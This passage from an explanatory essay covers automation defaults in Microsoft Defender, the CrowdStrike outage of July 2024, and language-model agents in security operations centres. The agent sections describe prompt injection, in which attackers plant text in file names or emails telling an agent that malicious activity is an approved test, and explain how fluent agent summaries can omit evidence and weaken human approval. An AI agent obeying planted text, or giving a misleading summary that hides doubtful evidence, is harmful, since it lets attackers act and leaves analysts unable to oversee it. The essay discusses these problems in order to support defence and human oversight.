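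Some of the difference is probably real, because malware stays in place while a removal request goes unanswered. But an organisation that answers within minutes would gain much less from full automation than one that leaves requests for days. The announcement also included no figure for harmless files removed by mistake, the problem that had led FireEye's customers to turn deletion off.

The change in February 2021 made a better comparison possible. Microsoft chose the date, so it could have compared the same customers before and after the switch, alongside customers whose settings had not changed. This would have accounted for many of the differences between organisations, although customers who sign up for previews may still be unusual.

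A default most affects customers who never open the settings page. In February 2021, some of them gave their software more autonomy without reviewing its record on their own machines. They relied on Microsoft's record, which covers far more computers than any one customer owns but is weaker evidence about unusual programs, such as those that run a hospital's scanners. They also had only thirty days from the announcement to prepare their staff.

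### Defaults in 2025 and 2026

By March 2025, Microsoft had removed the separate option for automated investigation from Defender for Endpoint's advanced settings and enabled the function by default. Administrators could still decide whether removals needed approval. In June 2026, Microsoft's instructions for device groups still recommended full automation. A related product, Defender for Business, applies full automation to all devices by default, according to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*.

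A larger change followed in September 2026. Microsoft (2026) had told customers in July that automated investigation in Defender for Endpoint would no longer run as a separate function. Instead, the always-running antivirus software would detect and respond to threats automatically. Microsoft described this as part of an effort "to lift the onus of protection from customers". Staff can no longer start an automated investigation by hand and have to run a full antivirus scan instead. Before 1 September, customers also had to rewrite any scripts that started these investigations.

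Microsoft did not explain in the notice what would happen to the approval settings. A hospital that relies on approving removals from its most sensitive servers should therefore use a harmless test file on a spare machine to check whether Defender still waits for approval.

The change brings malware removal closer to what the NATO workshop called a reflex, which an agent performs on its own and may not report. For common malware, this is probably what most customers want, since few analysts would learn much from approving each removal. But Microsoft warned that these investigations would no longer appear as a distinct type, which could affect monitoring and reporting. Customers who used those records to judge Defender's decisions will need to find the same evidence elsewhere, while Defender makes more of those decisions without them.

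## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, its product for detecting and stopping attacks. Windows computers running Falcon crashed around the world, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Falcon crashed while reading its new instructions. This was a different failure from the one FireEye's customers feared, in which the product misidentifies a harmless file as malware. Customers could choose how far Falcon could act against threats and when to install new versions of it, but neither setting applied to this update.

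### Why Falcon could stop a whole computer

Falcon's sensor, the software on each protected machine, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), this lets it watch programs start and files change, and block malicious ones immediately. It also loads while Windows is still starting, because some malware launches before ordinary programs do. But a fault in the kernel can crash the entire machine, whereas an ordinary program usually crashes alone.

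CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. A sensor release contains new code and the machine-learning models that run on the computer. Rapid Response Content contains rules that tell the existing code what to look for, so CrowdStrike can react to a new attack without changing the code. The company stresses that this content is data, not code, but it changes what code in the kernel does.

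CrowdStrike put each sensor release through automated and manual tests, then sent it to the company's own computers and to early adopters before other customers could install it. The release also had to pass Microsoft's certification tests. A new rule for an existing type of detection had to pass only an automatic check before CrowdStrike sent it to customers.

CrowdStrike was releasing 10 to 12 content updates a day in September 2024, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024). At that rate, a certified combination of code and rules would be out of date within hours. The NATO group worried about the same problem with agents that learn.

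### Twenty values and twenty-one fields

Each rule is a filled-in template. Each field holds a pattern, which the sensor compares with one piece of data about an event on the computer. In February 2024, sensor version 7.11 added a template for attacks that misuse named pipes, channels through which programs exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

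The mismatch went unnoticed because all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, as did the four rules that CrowdStrike released without trouble in March and April. A wildcard is a pattern that matches anything, so the sensor never read the missing value.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. An automatic validator compared the rules with the template's definition, which also listed 21 fields, and passed them. The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on a named pipe, the sensor tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20. It read the memory just past the end of the list and treated the contents as the address of the missing value. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

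CrowdStrike says it released the rules because of a stress test in March, its trust in the validator, and the success of earlier releases. But the validator relied on the faulty definition, and neither the stress test nor the earlier releases had made the sensor read the 21st value. Those four releases would have succeeded whether or not the field worked, so they were no evidence that it did, much as Patriot's hits on Scuds did not show that it could recognise aircraft.

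Falcon's overall record was much longer. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, Meyers (2024) told a congressional subcommittee on CrowdStrike's behalf that the company had protected people very successfully for more than a decade. At 11 updates a day, it would release about 4,000 a year. But even thousands of good updates do little to help predict what happens when a rule uses a field for the first time.

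### The repair

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty rules at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing them. Computers that connected later were safe. Those that had already crashed still had the faulty file on their disks, and the sensor loaded early each time they started. Geller (2026), a reporter for Cybersecurity Dive, describes computers restarting endlessly or stopping in recovery mode. The fix was to start each computer in safe mode, which loads a minimal version of Windows, and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google*.

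Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* mentions disruption to surgeries and emergency call centres, and millions of hours of manual work. Geller puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

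More than 97 per cent of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). These percentages include sensors that never went offline, so they make the repair look faster than it was.

### Which updates customers could delay

Before the outage, customers had detailed control over sensor releases but could not choose when rapid content arrived.

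| | Sensor releases | Rapid content before the outage | Rapid content afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Code, templates and machine-learning models | Rules that use existing templates | Rules that use existing templates |
| Does CrowdStrike release it in stages? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can customers delay it? | Yes, for example by staying one or two versions behind | No | Yes, by a number of hours or by pausing it |

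Delaying sensor updates probably gave customers little protection. The faulty rules crashed sensor versions 7.11 and later. Mount Holyoke College's staff guide, *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates*, explains that a sensor one version behind is usually not much more than 30 days old. If releases came about once a month, a customer two versions behind in July was running software from the spring, which already contained the mismatch.

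Limiting what Falcon could do about threats would not have helped either. Customers could choose whether the sensor only detected malicious activity or also blocked it, but the sensor crashed while evaluating a rule, before it could detect or block anything. The new rules were only meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, which usually seems the safest function to automate. The crash stopped the whole computer because the code that evaluated the rules ran in the kernel.

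Customers had therefore authorized CrowdStrike to change how software in their kernels behaved, several times a day, without their involvement. Some delegation was reasonable, because few hospitals could assess ten new detection rules a day, and an analyst who had to approve each one would soon approve them all without reading them. But a hospital could sensibly have decided which of its machines should get new rules first and how long the others should wait, and Falcon's interface did not offer that choice.

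### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list. It also changed the validator, began testing every field with something other than a wildcard, and started testing each new rule before release. It hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code.

CrowdStrike also began releasing its rapid content in stages. A new rule now goes first to a small group of machines, called a canary group, and then to successively larger groups, or rings. Before each step, the company checks for crashes, slow machines and surges in false alarms. If it finds a problem, it withdraws the rule.

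Customers can now choose when they receive content. CrowdStrike's *Content update policy* divides updates into four categories: sensor operations, system-critical content, vulnerability management and rapid response. For each category, customers can assign a group of machines to early access or general availability, or pause updates. They can also set a delay in hours. CrowdStrike also offers release notes by subscription.

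The hospital could put a few reception computers on early access and have the infusion-pump server wait a day. This helps only if someone watches the reception computers and can extend the server's delay when those computers crash. Someone must also keep track of any pause, because if staff forget to lift it, the machine's rules become increasingly old. The screen should therefore show each machine's policy and the age of its rules.

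Delays also depend on someone else installing the update first. If every customer chose to wait 24 hours, a faulty rule would crash all their machines a day later. Customers who volunteer for early access, whom The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024) describes as essentially guinea pigs, reduce this problem, as does CrowdStrike's own staging.

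### Moving security software out of the kernel

Microsoft launched its Windows Resiliency Initiative four months after the outage. *Windows security* set out a new requirement that security companies in Microsoft's partner programme release all product updates gradually, in rings, and monitor the effects. Microsoft also began building a way for security products to work outside the kernel, in user mode, where ordinary programs run. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of this for selected partners in July 2025.

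The resulting Windows endpoint security platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next*. Windows now monitors files, processes and some other parts of the system and notifies the security product, which can block what it classifies as malicious. Windows also has ways to recover if the product or one of its rules causes problems during startup.

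Products will take longer to change. Sophos and Bitdefender planned their first versions for the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike for early 2027. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" Falcon's protection in the kernel, so it evidently does not intend to leave the kernel soon. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* points out that Microsoft has not banned security companies from the kernel, and that a product in user mode can still freeze or apply a wrong rule. Moving a product to user mode makes its failures easier to contain without making its rules more accurate.

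Running security software in user mode may also weaken protection. Experts told Geller in March 2026, before the platform's release, that user mode was slower and gave security software no more power than malware, so malware would have a better chance of shutting it down. Microsoft's platform is meant to deal with these problems, but customers cannot judge how well it does until several products have used it against real attackers.

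Microsoft's Quick Machine Recovery detects widespread startup failures and downloads a fix. On business editions of Windows, it is off until an administrator turns it on. A hospital has to decide before an outage whether to enable it, because during one its administrators may be unable to change settings on the machines that need repair.

### Hours of exposure against a smaller failure

Security companies have good reason to send out rules quickly. Help Net Security's *Elastic Defend now covers 800+ vulnerable drivers* (2026) describes an attack in which criminals install a genuine, signed driver with a known flaw and use it to get into the kernel, where they can disable the security software. Attackers learn of a flawed driver on the day it becomes public, but vendors may not block it until their next product release. Elastic, another security company, therefore separated its rules for blocking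 these drivers from its release cycle. Its system generates the rules automatically and deploys them at once, and customers don't have to do anything.

However, writing an update can take much longer than staging it. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches RoguePlanet Defender Flaw That Can Grant SYSTEM Privileges* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a flaw in Defender nearly a month after details became public. Defender checks for updates at least daily by default, so the fix could spread quickly. A few hours of staging would have added little to that month. The researcher who found the flaw also claimed that other changes in the same update made Defender leak small amounts of data, so even an urgent repair may need a trial.

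Suppose, as a simplified example, that a vendor protects a million computers and releases 4,000 updates a year, one of which crashes every machine that receives it. If the vendor sends each update to 10,000 machines first and waits four hours before sending it to the rest, the bad update crashes 10,000 machines instead of a million, but the other 3,999 updates reach most machines four hours later.

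In exchange, 990,000 machines get each good update four hours late. Suppose attackers break into one in a million of the waiting machines every hour, using a technique that the update would have blocked. The delay then allows about four extra break-ins per update, or 16,000 a year, and prevents 990,000 crashes. Staging is worthwhile unless an average break-in does more than about 62 times as much harm as a crash. The average break-in might be that harmful, since one can spread ransomware through a hospital.

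Shortening the wait to an hour cuts the extra break-ins to about 4,000 and raises the break-even point to 250. An hour is probably enough to notice a fault like the one of 19 July, which crashed machines so quickly that CrowdStrike withdrew the rules within 78 minutes. The wait can also depend on the update's purpose. A rule that blocks malware already spreading between hospitals might wait only minutes, while rules that only gather information, like those of 19 July, could wait until the afternoon.

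The calculation assumes that the fault will appear on the first machines during the wait. A hospital that tests updates only on identical reception computers may miss a fault that affects the old workstation that runs its scanner.

### When the update is a new model

Some defensive agents rely on a machine-learning model, which the vendor may retrain or replace. Falcon's models came with sensor releases, so in 2024 customers could already delay a new model but not a new rule. The outage shows that customers need control over both, because after either kind of update an agent's past performance can stop being a reliable guide to how it will behave.

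Staged rollouts, delays and the ability to restore the previous version are therefore useful for models too. The log should record which model made each decision so the hospital can tell whether a run of mistakes began with an update. These controls are separate from limits on what an agent may do. CrowdStrike (2026), for example, advertises settings that let customers choose each AI agent's autonomy, from requiring human approval to acting fully autonomously. A new model can change how well an agent performs even when its autonomy setting stays the same.

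But the July fault was an error in reading a file, and a model's bad judgement would be harder to catch. The sensor visibly crashed on many machines for the same reason, and CrowdStrike could then add a check that ruled out that error. A retrained model might misjudge a few unusual cases while otherwise working normally, and no simple check can rule that out.

A short trial on a few machines could easily miss this. Suppose the hospital's new model wrongly isolates one healthy machine in 10,000 each day. A trial on 100 machines would have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the error on any given day. The hospital would learn more by running both the old and new models on the same events, including past incidents whose outcomes it knows, and letting only the old one act. An analyst could then focus on cases where the models disagree, though she would miss any mistake that both make.

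## Language-model agents in security operations centres

Some defensive agents now use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can interpret and write both prose and computer commands. Security operations centres can give these agents work that earlier software left to analysts, such as finding out what caused an alert and deciding how to respond. Most published research systems still need a person's approval at important points, but that person often decides by reading the agent's written account, so that account has become part of the interface.

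### From an alert to a proposed response

A language model on its own only produces text. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "agent" for a system in which the model plans, uses other software as tools, observes the results and adjusts its next steps. In a security operations centre, those tools might search logs, look up known threats or isolate a computer.

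Suppose the hospital installs an agent of this kind, and one night the antivirus software reports an unusual command on a reception computer. The agent first triages the alert, which means judging whether it deserves attention and how urgently. It then investigates, following the typical steps described in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). It retrieves the alert's details, checks the history of the machine and its user, runs any suspicious file in a sandbox, compares the results with reports of known attacks, and writes up its findings. Finally, it proposes isolating the computer or, if it has permission, isolates it.

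An analyst who might once have read forty log entries to reach a conclusion now sees a short summary, a severity score, and buttons to approve or refuse isolating the affected computer. She might read, for example, that an email attachment installed a remote-control program. Links from each statement to the log entry behind it let her check the statements that matter; without them, she can judge only whether the summary sounds plausible.

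The analyst may never see the alerts the agent closed. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC where only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts came from real attacks. At that rate, if the hospital gets 10,000 alerts a day, about one comes from a real attack. An agent that closed every alert would be right 99.99 per cent of the time and miss every attack. An agent that caught the real attack and correctly closed 99 per cent of the harmless alerts would still send the analyst about 100 false alarms.

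Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless as a track record, so the hospital needs separate counts of false alarms and missed attacks. Missed attacks are hard to count because a random sample of closed alerts will rarely contain one. The hospital could stage harmless imitation attacks and see whether the agent closes the resulting alerts.

Unlike older security software, language models can also mistake the text they are processing for instructions, and much of the text in a SOC comes from attackers. An attacker might use a file name or an email to tell the agent that the activity is part of an approved test. This technique is called prompt injection, and Ndichu and colleagues consider protection against it an urgent priority as agents gain the ability to act.

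### How much autonomy these systems have

In a 2025 survey, since revised, Shahriar and colleagues used four levels of autonomy to classify 35 defensive systems and 47 offensive ones, which look for and exploit weaknesses.

| Level | What the system may do | Defensive systems | Offensive systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only recommend | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | Assist a human operator | 15 | 3 |
| 2 | Carry out parts of a task, with approval at critical points | 10 | 5 |
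| 3 | Plan and act from start to finish with little or no human involvement | 5 | 39 |

Only 14 per cent of the defensive systems reach the top level, compared with 83 per cent of the offensive ones. Shahriar and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the risks that developers will accept. Offensive agents often run in a sandbox, where a failed attempt does little harm, while a defensive agent that isolates the wrong machine could disconnect a hospital ward.

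These levels describe the authority designers intended a system to have, which may differ from what a customer allows. They also apply to a whole system rather than to each kind of action. One of the few defensive examples at Level 3 analyses reports about attackers, where a mistake is less immediately disruptive than wrongly isolating a machine. Few published systems deal with containment. The survey counts 27 papers on detecting attacks and six on responding to them.

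Ndichu and colleagues' survey seems at first to contradict this account. They reviewed 87 core studies of software that screens alerts and classed 55 as automation, which runs without an analyst's feedback. In another 25, the software helped analysts make decisions, and in the remaining seven, people and software adapted to each other.

The difference comes mostly from what the software does. Researchers have been much more willing to automate the selection of what analysts see than actions on the network. Of the 41 studies on filtering alerts or linking related ones, 39 were classed as automation, compared with only six of the 20 on language models and other generative AI.

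A wrongly dropped alert can let a theft continue, as the overlooked alerts at Target did, though filtering seems safer because nothing stops working when software drops an alert. An analyst cannot overrule a decision she doesn't know about, so a SOC that requires approval for every isolation may still have given software a great deal of power over which isolations anyone considers.

### What field studies have found

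Only nine of the 87 studies used real SOC data or observed a working SOC. Two of the nine involved generative AI, and neither had been peer-reviewed. In one, Microsoft tested its Security Copilot assistant on 149 novice analysts in a randomised trial. Novices with the assistant worked about 26 per cent faster and were 7 per cent more accurate. However, Microsoft was evaluating its own product, and participants knew whether they had it.

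The other study followed 45 analysts at one organisation for ten months, during which they sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, an early OpenAI model. That is about seven queries per analyst per month, but some analysts became regular users, so many of the others must have sent fewer. About 31 per cent of the queries were about understanding, analysing or writing computer commands, and 22 per cent were about writing or editing text. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of what they were seeing rather than to hand over high-stakes decisions. They also note that counting queries does not measure whether investigations improved.

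Analysts in that study chose when to consult the model. An agent that triages the whole queue shows them its assessment whether or not they want it, often before they have formed their own. The study provides good evidence that analysts will use a language model as a reference tool, but little evidence of how they would supervise an agent.

### A formula that ties autonomy to trust

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide how much autonomy an agent should have. It defines five levels, each with a range on a scale from 0 (manual) to 1 (fully autonomous).

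| Level | Autonomy, A | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0 | Analysts do everything by hand |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | The software ranks alerts and recommends actions, and analysts decide |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | The software prepares responses and waits for approval of critical ones |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | The software carries out defined tasks, while analysts supervise and handle exceptions |
| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | The software runs routine operations, while analysts audit it and set policy |

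This is a different scale from Shahriar and colleagues', whose Level 3 is closer to Level 4 here. Three equations connect autonomy, human involvement and trust:

A = 1 − (λ1·C + λ2·R)(1 − T)

H = 1 − A

T = α1·E + α2·P + α3·(1 − U)

In the first equation, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is trust in the agent. The weights λ1 and λ2 set how strongly complexity and risk count. H is human involvement, with 1 meaning full human control. Trust depends on how well the agent explains itself (E), its past performance (P) and the uncertainty of its output (U). The weights α1, α2 and α3 set the importance of each and add up to 1. Every quantity is meant to lie between 0 and 1.

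The first bracket in the equation for A represents how much caution the task calls for, and the second represents how much trust is missing. Because the equation multiplies them, autonomy falls substantially only when both are large.

Suppose the hospital uses the equations to decide how freely its agent may isolate machines. It sets complexity at 0.6 and risk at 0.8, with weights of 0.5 each, so the first bracket is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. Performance and uncertainty are both 0.5, and E is only 0.2 because the agent's explanations are poor. The three parts of trust have equal weight, so trust is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.40, and autonomy is 1 − 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.58. This is Level 2, so the agent must wait for approval.

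Now the vendor improves the explanations and E rises to 0.9. Trust becomes (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.63, and autonomy becomes 1 − 0.7 × 0.37 = 0.74. This moves the agent to Level 3, where it may isolate machines without asking, although it has become no better at recognising malware.

Improving the agent's performance would have raised its autonomy less than improving its explanations did. With a perfect record (P = 1) and the original poor explanations, its autonomy would be just under 0.70, compared with 0.74 for a mediocre record and good explanations. An agent with the worst possible record (P = 0) would reach 0.77 if its explanations were perfect and its output showed no uncertainty.

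An analyst who understands how an agent reached its conclusion can catch more of its mistakes, but this is useful only if she can still stop the action. Good explanations are therefore a better argument for Level 2, where she reads them before approving, than for Level 3, where the agent may have acted before she reads them.

The formula also lets trust cancel out risk. If T is 1, the second bracket is zero and A is 1, however dangerous the task. No real agent will earn perfect trust, but the problem begins well below T = 1. With weights of 0.5, A equals T for the riskiest and most complex task. A trust score of 0.9 would put the agent at Level 4, even if the task were disconnecting the infusion-pump server. This conflicts with the rest of Mohsin and colleagues' framework, which keeps critical decisions under human control.

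A simple fix would be for people to set a maximum autonomy level for each kind of action before doing any calculation. Trust could then raise the agent's autonomy only up to that limit. The hospital might cap isolation of the infusion-pump server at Level 2, whatever the agent's score.

It is also unclear whose trust T measures. Mohsin and colleagues describe it as an analyst's confidence in the agent, but the equation contains only features of the agent, so two analysts with opposite opinions of the agent would get the same T. If the hospital instead based T on how much its analysts said they trusted the agent, overtrust would directly increase the agent's permissions.

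The equations work better as a list of things to consider than as a way to calculate permissions. Mohsin and colleagues don't derive the weights from data. If both λ weights are 1, a task with maximum risk, maximum complexity and no trust gives A = −1, which is meaningless on their scale.

### Human involvement is more than what autonomy leaves over

In the equation H = 1 − A, human involvement falls by exactly as much as autonomy rises. This is reasonable if involvement means only the share of decisions that formally need a person, but not if it means the attention and work that people actually contribute.

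Low autonomy does not guarantee that anyone is involved. Mohsin and colleagues cite a study in which SOC teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67 per cent of them. If those teams' software only ranked alerts, the equation would give a human involvement value of 0.6 or more, even though the teams ignored about 3,000 alerts a day.

High autonomy can also require more from people, as the hospital's analyst found when a sixty-second warning replaced approval. At Level 4, someone still has to audit decisions, revise policies and take over when the agent fails, though this work happens at a different time and often falls to a more senior person.

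A hospital that cut its night shift in proportion to H could be left with too few analysts. In the worked example, H falls from 0.42 to 0.26 when the explanations improve, which would mean a cut of almost 40 per cent. But the agent would now be isolating machines by itself, so analysts would need time to review those isolations and reconnect machines it had wrongly cut off.

Shahriar and colleagues treat the need for approval and the ability to act as separate properties, since a system can have both. It would be more useful for the hospital to record separately which actions need approval, how long analysts spend on each one, and how often analysts change the outcome.

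### CyberAlly and the simulated seaport

Mohsin and colleagues illustrate their framework with CyberAlly, an assistant they built on OpenAI's GPT models. They tested it on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence. The range used 55 virtual machines to imitate a seaport, and the exercises set four attackers against ten defenders. In three scenarios, the attackers tried to falsify readings from the shipping channel's depth sensors, disrupt a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and derail an autonomous train.

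The defenders worked with CyberAlly through Slack, a workplace chat service. CyberAlly ranked incoming alerts, archived those it classified as harmless and sent the rest to them with an explanation and a recommendation. The defenders could then approve the recommendation, escalate the alert or give feedback.

At first, the defenders checked everything CyberAlly produced. After seeing it classify phishing emails correctly, they let it handle routine classifications under supervision. Later they let it isolate machines and block network addresses under agreed rules, while they watched and sometimes reversed its actions. By the last scenario, it was handling most routine work by itself.

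The defenders struggled with CyberAlly's questions and answers at first, then learned to phrase their requests better. The developers had to adjust the alert thresholds so that the assistant did not add to the overload. The underlying model also made false assumptions about security events until they trained it on relevant data. This is a small example of the joint development that the NATO workshop recommended.

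Mohsin and colleagues report that with CyberAlly, the share of false positives among alerts fell from 70 to 35 per cent, investigations took one hour instead of three, and the average time to respond to an incident fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. But they describe no control group of defenders who faced the same attacks without CyberAlly, so practice or differences between the exercises could explain some of the improvement. The developers had also trained the assistant on two years of simulated incidents and data from five of the project's exercises, so it may have been much better suited to this kind of network than to a new customer's.

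The demonstration also did not measure trust. The defenders checked less over time, which could mean they trusted CyberAlly more or were busy. Mohsin and colleagues report no values for explainability, performance or uncertainty at any stage, so the demonstration did not test their equations either.

The biggest gap is that a count of wrong actions is missing. Mohsin and colleagues write that misclassifications were rare, but relaxing supervision makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose an agent gets five decisions in every hundred wrong. Defenders who check all hundred will find five mistakes, but if they later check only twenty, they will find about one, and the agent will seem to have improved fivefold. Checking the same random share of decisions at every level of autonomy would have avoided this.

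Bold actions also carry little risk in a simulation. In the train scenario, CyberAlly isolated some of the industrial controllers when it detected abnormal commands affecting the train's speed and unloading. On a real railway, cutting off a controller while a train is moving could be more dangerous than the attack. The demonstration shows that people will give a language-model agent more freedom over a few exercises and that one system can operate at several levels of autonomy, but not that CyberAlly's performance justified that freedom.

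### How analysts' trust forms

*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, July 2026) reports an experiment on how people come to rely on such an agent. Participants triaged alerts in a simulated SOC with help from an AI tool. Some alerts were clearly harmless, some clearly malicious, and others ambiguous or misleading. For each one, the tool recommended a priority and severity, with a short explanation and cues about its confidence. The tool was designed to be unreliable at times.

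Each participant completed one session alone. The researchers recorded decisions, response times and disagreements with the tool, asked participants to explain their reasoning as they went, and interviewed them briefly afterwards. The participants were familiar with technical systems and alerts, but not all were professional SOC analysts.

Some participants relied on the tool more and more. They decided faster, disagreed with it less often and began to describe their choices as "obvious". Others saw bad recommendations early in the session and stayed sceptical, and they kept checking and overriding the tool even when its later recommendations were right. Both patterns tended to last once established, though a serious failure was more likely to change people's minds than a gradual improvement.

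How the tool presented its advice also affected decisions. Participants accepted recommendations more readily when the wording was assertive than when it was hedged, and some mentioned the tool's tone when explaining why they had agreed. Assertive wording could persuade even sceptical participants. A run of high-confidence recommendations sped up the shift towards automatic acceptance, while more varied confidence encouraged participants to think. Participants also agreed more with visually prominent recommendations.

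These findings are plausible, but the evidence for them is hard to judge. Malamas and Koutras do not state in the text how many people took part or how large the effects were. They write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, yet they compare participants who met an early misleading recommendation with others who did not. Perhaps only some participants noticed that the early advice was wrong. If so, the sceptical group may have been more careful or skilled from the start, and the early errors may have revealed their scepticism rather than caused it.

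The fixed order also complicates the findings about wording. If a particular alert always came with assertive language, its content could have influenced people as much as its tone. Malamas and Koutras report that the cues worked independently of alert quality, but do not explain how they separated the two. A stronger experiment would randomly assign participants to see the same recommendation in confident or cautious wording, and place the first error early for some and late for others.

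A single session also cannot show how long first impressions last. F-16 pilots' early doubts about Auto GCAS faded over three years. SOC analysts' early doubts about an agent might fade in the same way, provided someone investigates closed alerts and tells the analysts when the agent was right.

If assertive wording does increase acceptance, the hospital has to manage the agent's wording as carefully as its permissions. A model update could change the agent's tone, and approval rates could rise without any improvement in its judgement. The hospital could guard against this by having the agent state its confidence in a fixed format, based on its measured record for that type of alert. "Correct in 41 of the last 50 similar cases" gives an analyst more information than "this is clearly malicious".

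### What happens to analysts' skills

SOCs usually give triage to their most junior analysts, who learn what normal activity looks like by working through thousands of harmless alerts. Some later move on to investigating incidents and hunting for hidden attackers. An agent that takes over triage removes work that is tedious but is also how many analysts learn the job.

Bainbridge's account of industrial operators gives a good reason to expect skills to decline, but there is little direct evidence of this from SOCs. Microsoft's trial measured what novices could do with an assistant, and the ten-month study recorded how analysts used one. Neither shows how well people perform without the tool after relying on it for months. The participants who came to find their decisions "obvious" exercised less scrutiny, but one session is too short to show a loss of skill.

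Language models could also help people learn. Mohsin and colleagues describe a study by Cohen and colleagues in which two analysts and an AI system classified messages from hacker forums and learned from each other's decisions. The system became more accurate, and the analysts came to understand the threats better. The analysts kept making judgements and comparing them with the system's, which may be why they learned. An analyst who only approves finished conclusions gets much less of this practice.

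Mohsin and colleagues also argue that AI assistance can help less experienced analysts work at a higher level. That may be true while the agent is working and the attack is familiar, but the hospital still needs someone who can manage when the agent is offline or an attacker has fooled it. If novices perform like experts with the agent's help, the hospital may not notice that nobody on the night shift has an expert's skills.

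The hospital could have its analysts triage a few alerts each shift before they see the agent's verdict. This would keep them in practice and let the hospital check the agent against answers that its summary had not influenced. Every few months, the analysts could investigate a past incident without the agent. If their results got worse over time, the hospital would have evidence that the research so far lacks.

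### Why an approval button is not oversight

Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that people can provide accountability only if they have evidence they can inspect, enough time to use it, and the authority to intervene. An analyst who has only a generated summary and an approval button may have none of these, so a SOC can require approval for every action and still have little control over its agent.

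A summary is an especially weak basis for approval. Dykstra points out that human colleagues often signal the limits of what they know by hedging or asking someone else. Language models, however, tend to write with much the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds. The summary may also omit a log entry that would have made the analyst hesitate, and she cannot detect the omission by reading the summary more carefully.

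Attackers can exploit this by planting misleading text for the agent to include in its account, or by waiting until the analyst has a long queue and is approving requests quickly. In either case, the record would show that a person had authorised the action.

Dykstra's main remedy is to separate the evidence from the agent that benefits from it. An agent should preserve the inputs it considered, the tools it used and the alternatives it rejected, but it should not control the logs or tests that people use to judge it. The hospital's approval screen, for example, could show the machine's recent activity, taken directly from the network logs, beside the agent's summary. A second language model could also look for errors, but if it used the same data and instructions as the first, it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

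Checking evidence takes time, so a SOC that measures only speed will discourage it. Ndichu and colleagues propose comparing the time an investigation takes by hand with the total time it takes with AI, including the time people spend verifying the result. Suppose an investigation takes 30 minutes by hand and 20 minutes with the agent, including 12 minutes the analyst spends checking the agent's work. The agent makes her 1.5 times as fast. If she stops checking, the investigation takes eight minutes and the agent seems to make her 3.75 times as fast. The measure is useful, but the hospital would need to report it together with the number of errors, because otherwise an analyst who approved everything without reading it would appear to perform best.

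Nobody can check every action this carefully, so the hospital has to decide where approval is worth the delay. Dykstra suggests letting a cyber-defence agent contain a threat temporarily on its own, but requiring an operator to confirm any lasting change to security policy. For instance, the agent could isolate a reception computer for fifteen minutes, containing the malware while the analyst looks at the evidence and decides whether to extend the isolation. This approach would suit the infusion-pump server less well, because even a brief disconnection could do harm.

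Dykstra also thinks an agent's permissions should narrow when it has less evidence. The equations of Mohsin and colleagues reduce autonomy only slightly as uncertainty rises. In the worked example with good explanations, raising uncertainty from 0.5 to its maximum of 1 lowers autonomy from 0.74 to 0.63, a value between Levels 2 and 3. A stricter rule would make the agent go back to asking for approval whenever an important data source was missing.

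Dykstra's argument is conceptual, and he reports no experiment showing that SOCs with these safeguards make better decisions, but he proposes ways to test them. An auditor could pick a past action and try to trace each claim behind it to evidence and a responsible person. The auditor could also change something the agent depends on, such as a log feed or a tool's permissions, and measure how long the system takes to detect that earlier approvals may no longer be valid. The hospital could run this test at a quiet time by switching off one ward's logs and checking whether the agent still asked to isolate machines there with the same confidence.

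## General-purpose AI agents and the habits of their users

Coding agents are language-model programs that write, run and repair software on a user's instructions. Like the operators of defensive systems, their users have to decide how much an agent may do without asking. Developers of these agents can watch thousands of people make that decision and revise it with experience, whereas the ten-month study of GPT-4 in a SOC followed 45 analysts.

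### From checking each step to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, including interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code. A user types a request, and Claude Code reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic calls this a turn. At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, but they could choose to have every action approved automatically.

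The figures below cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

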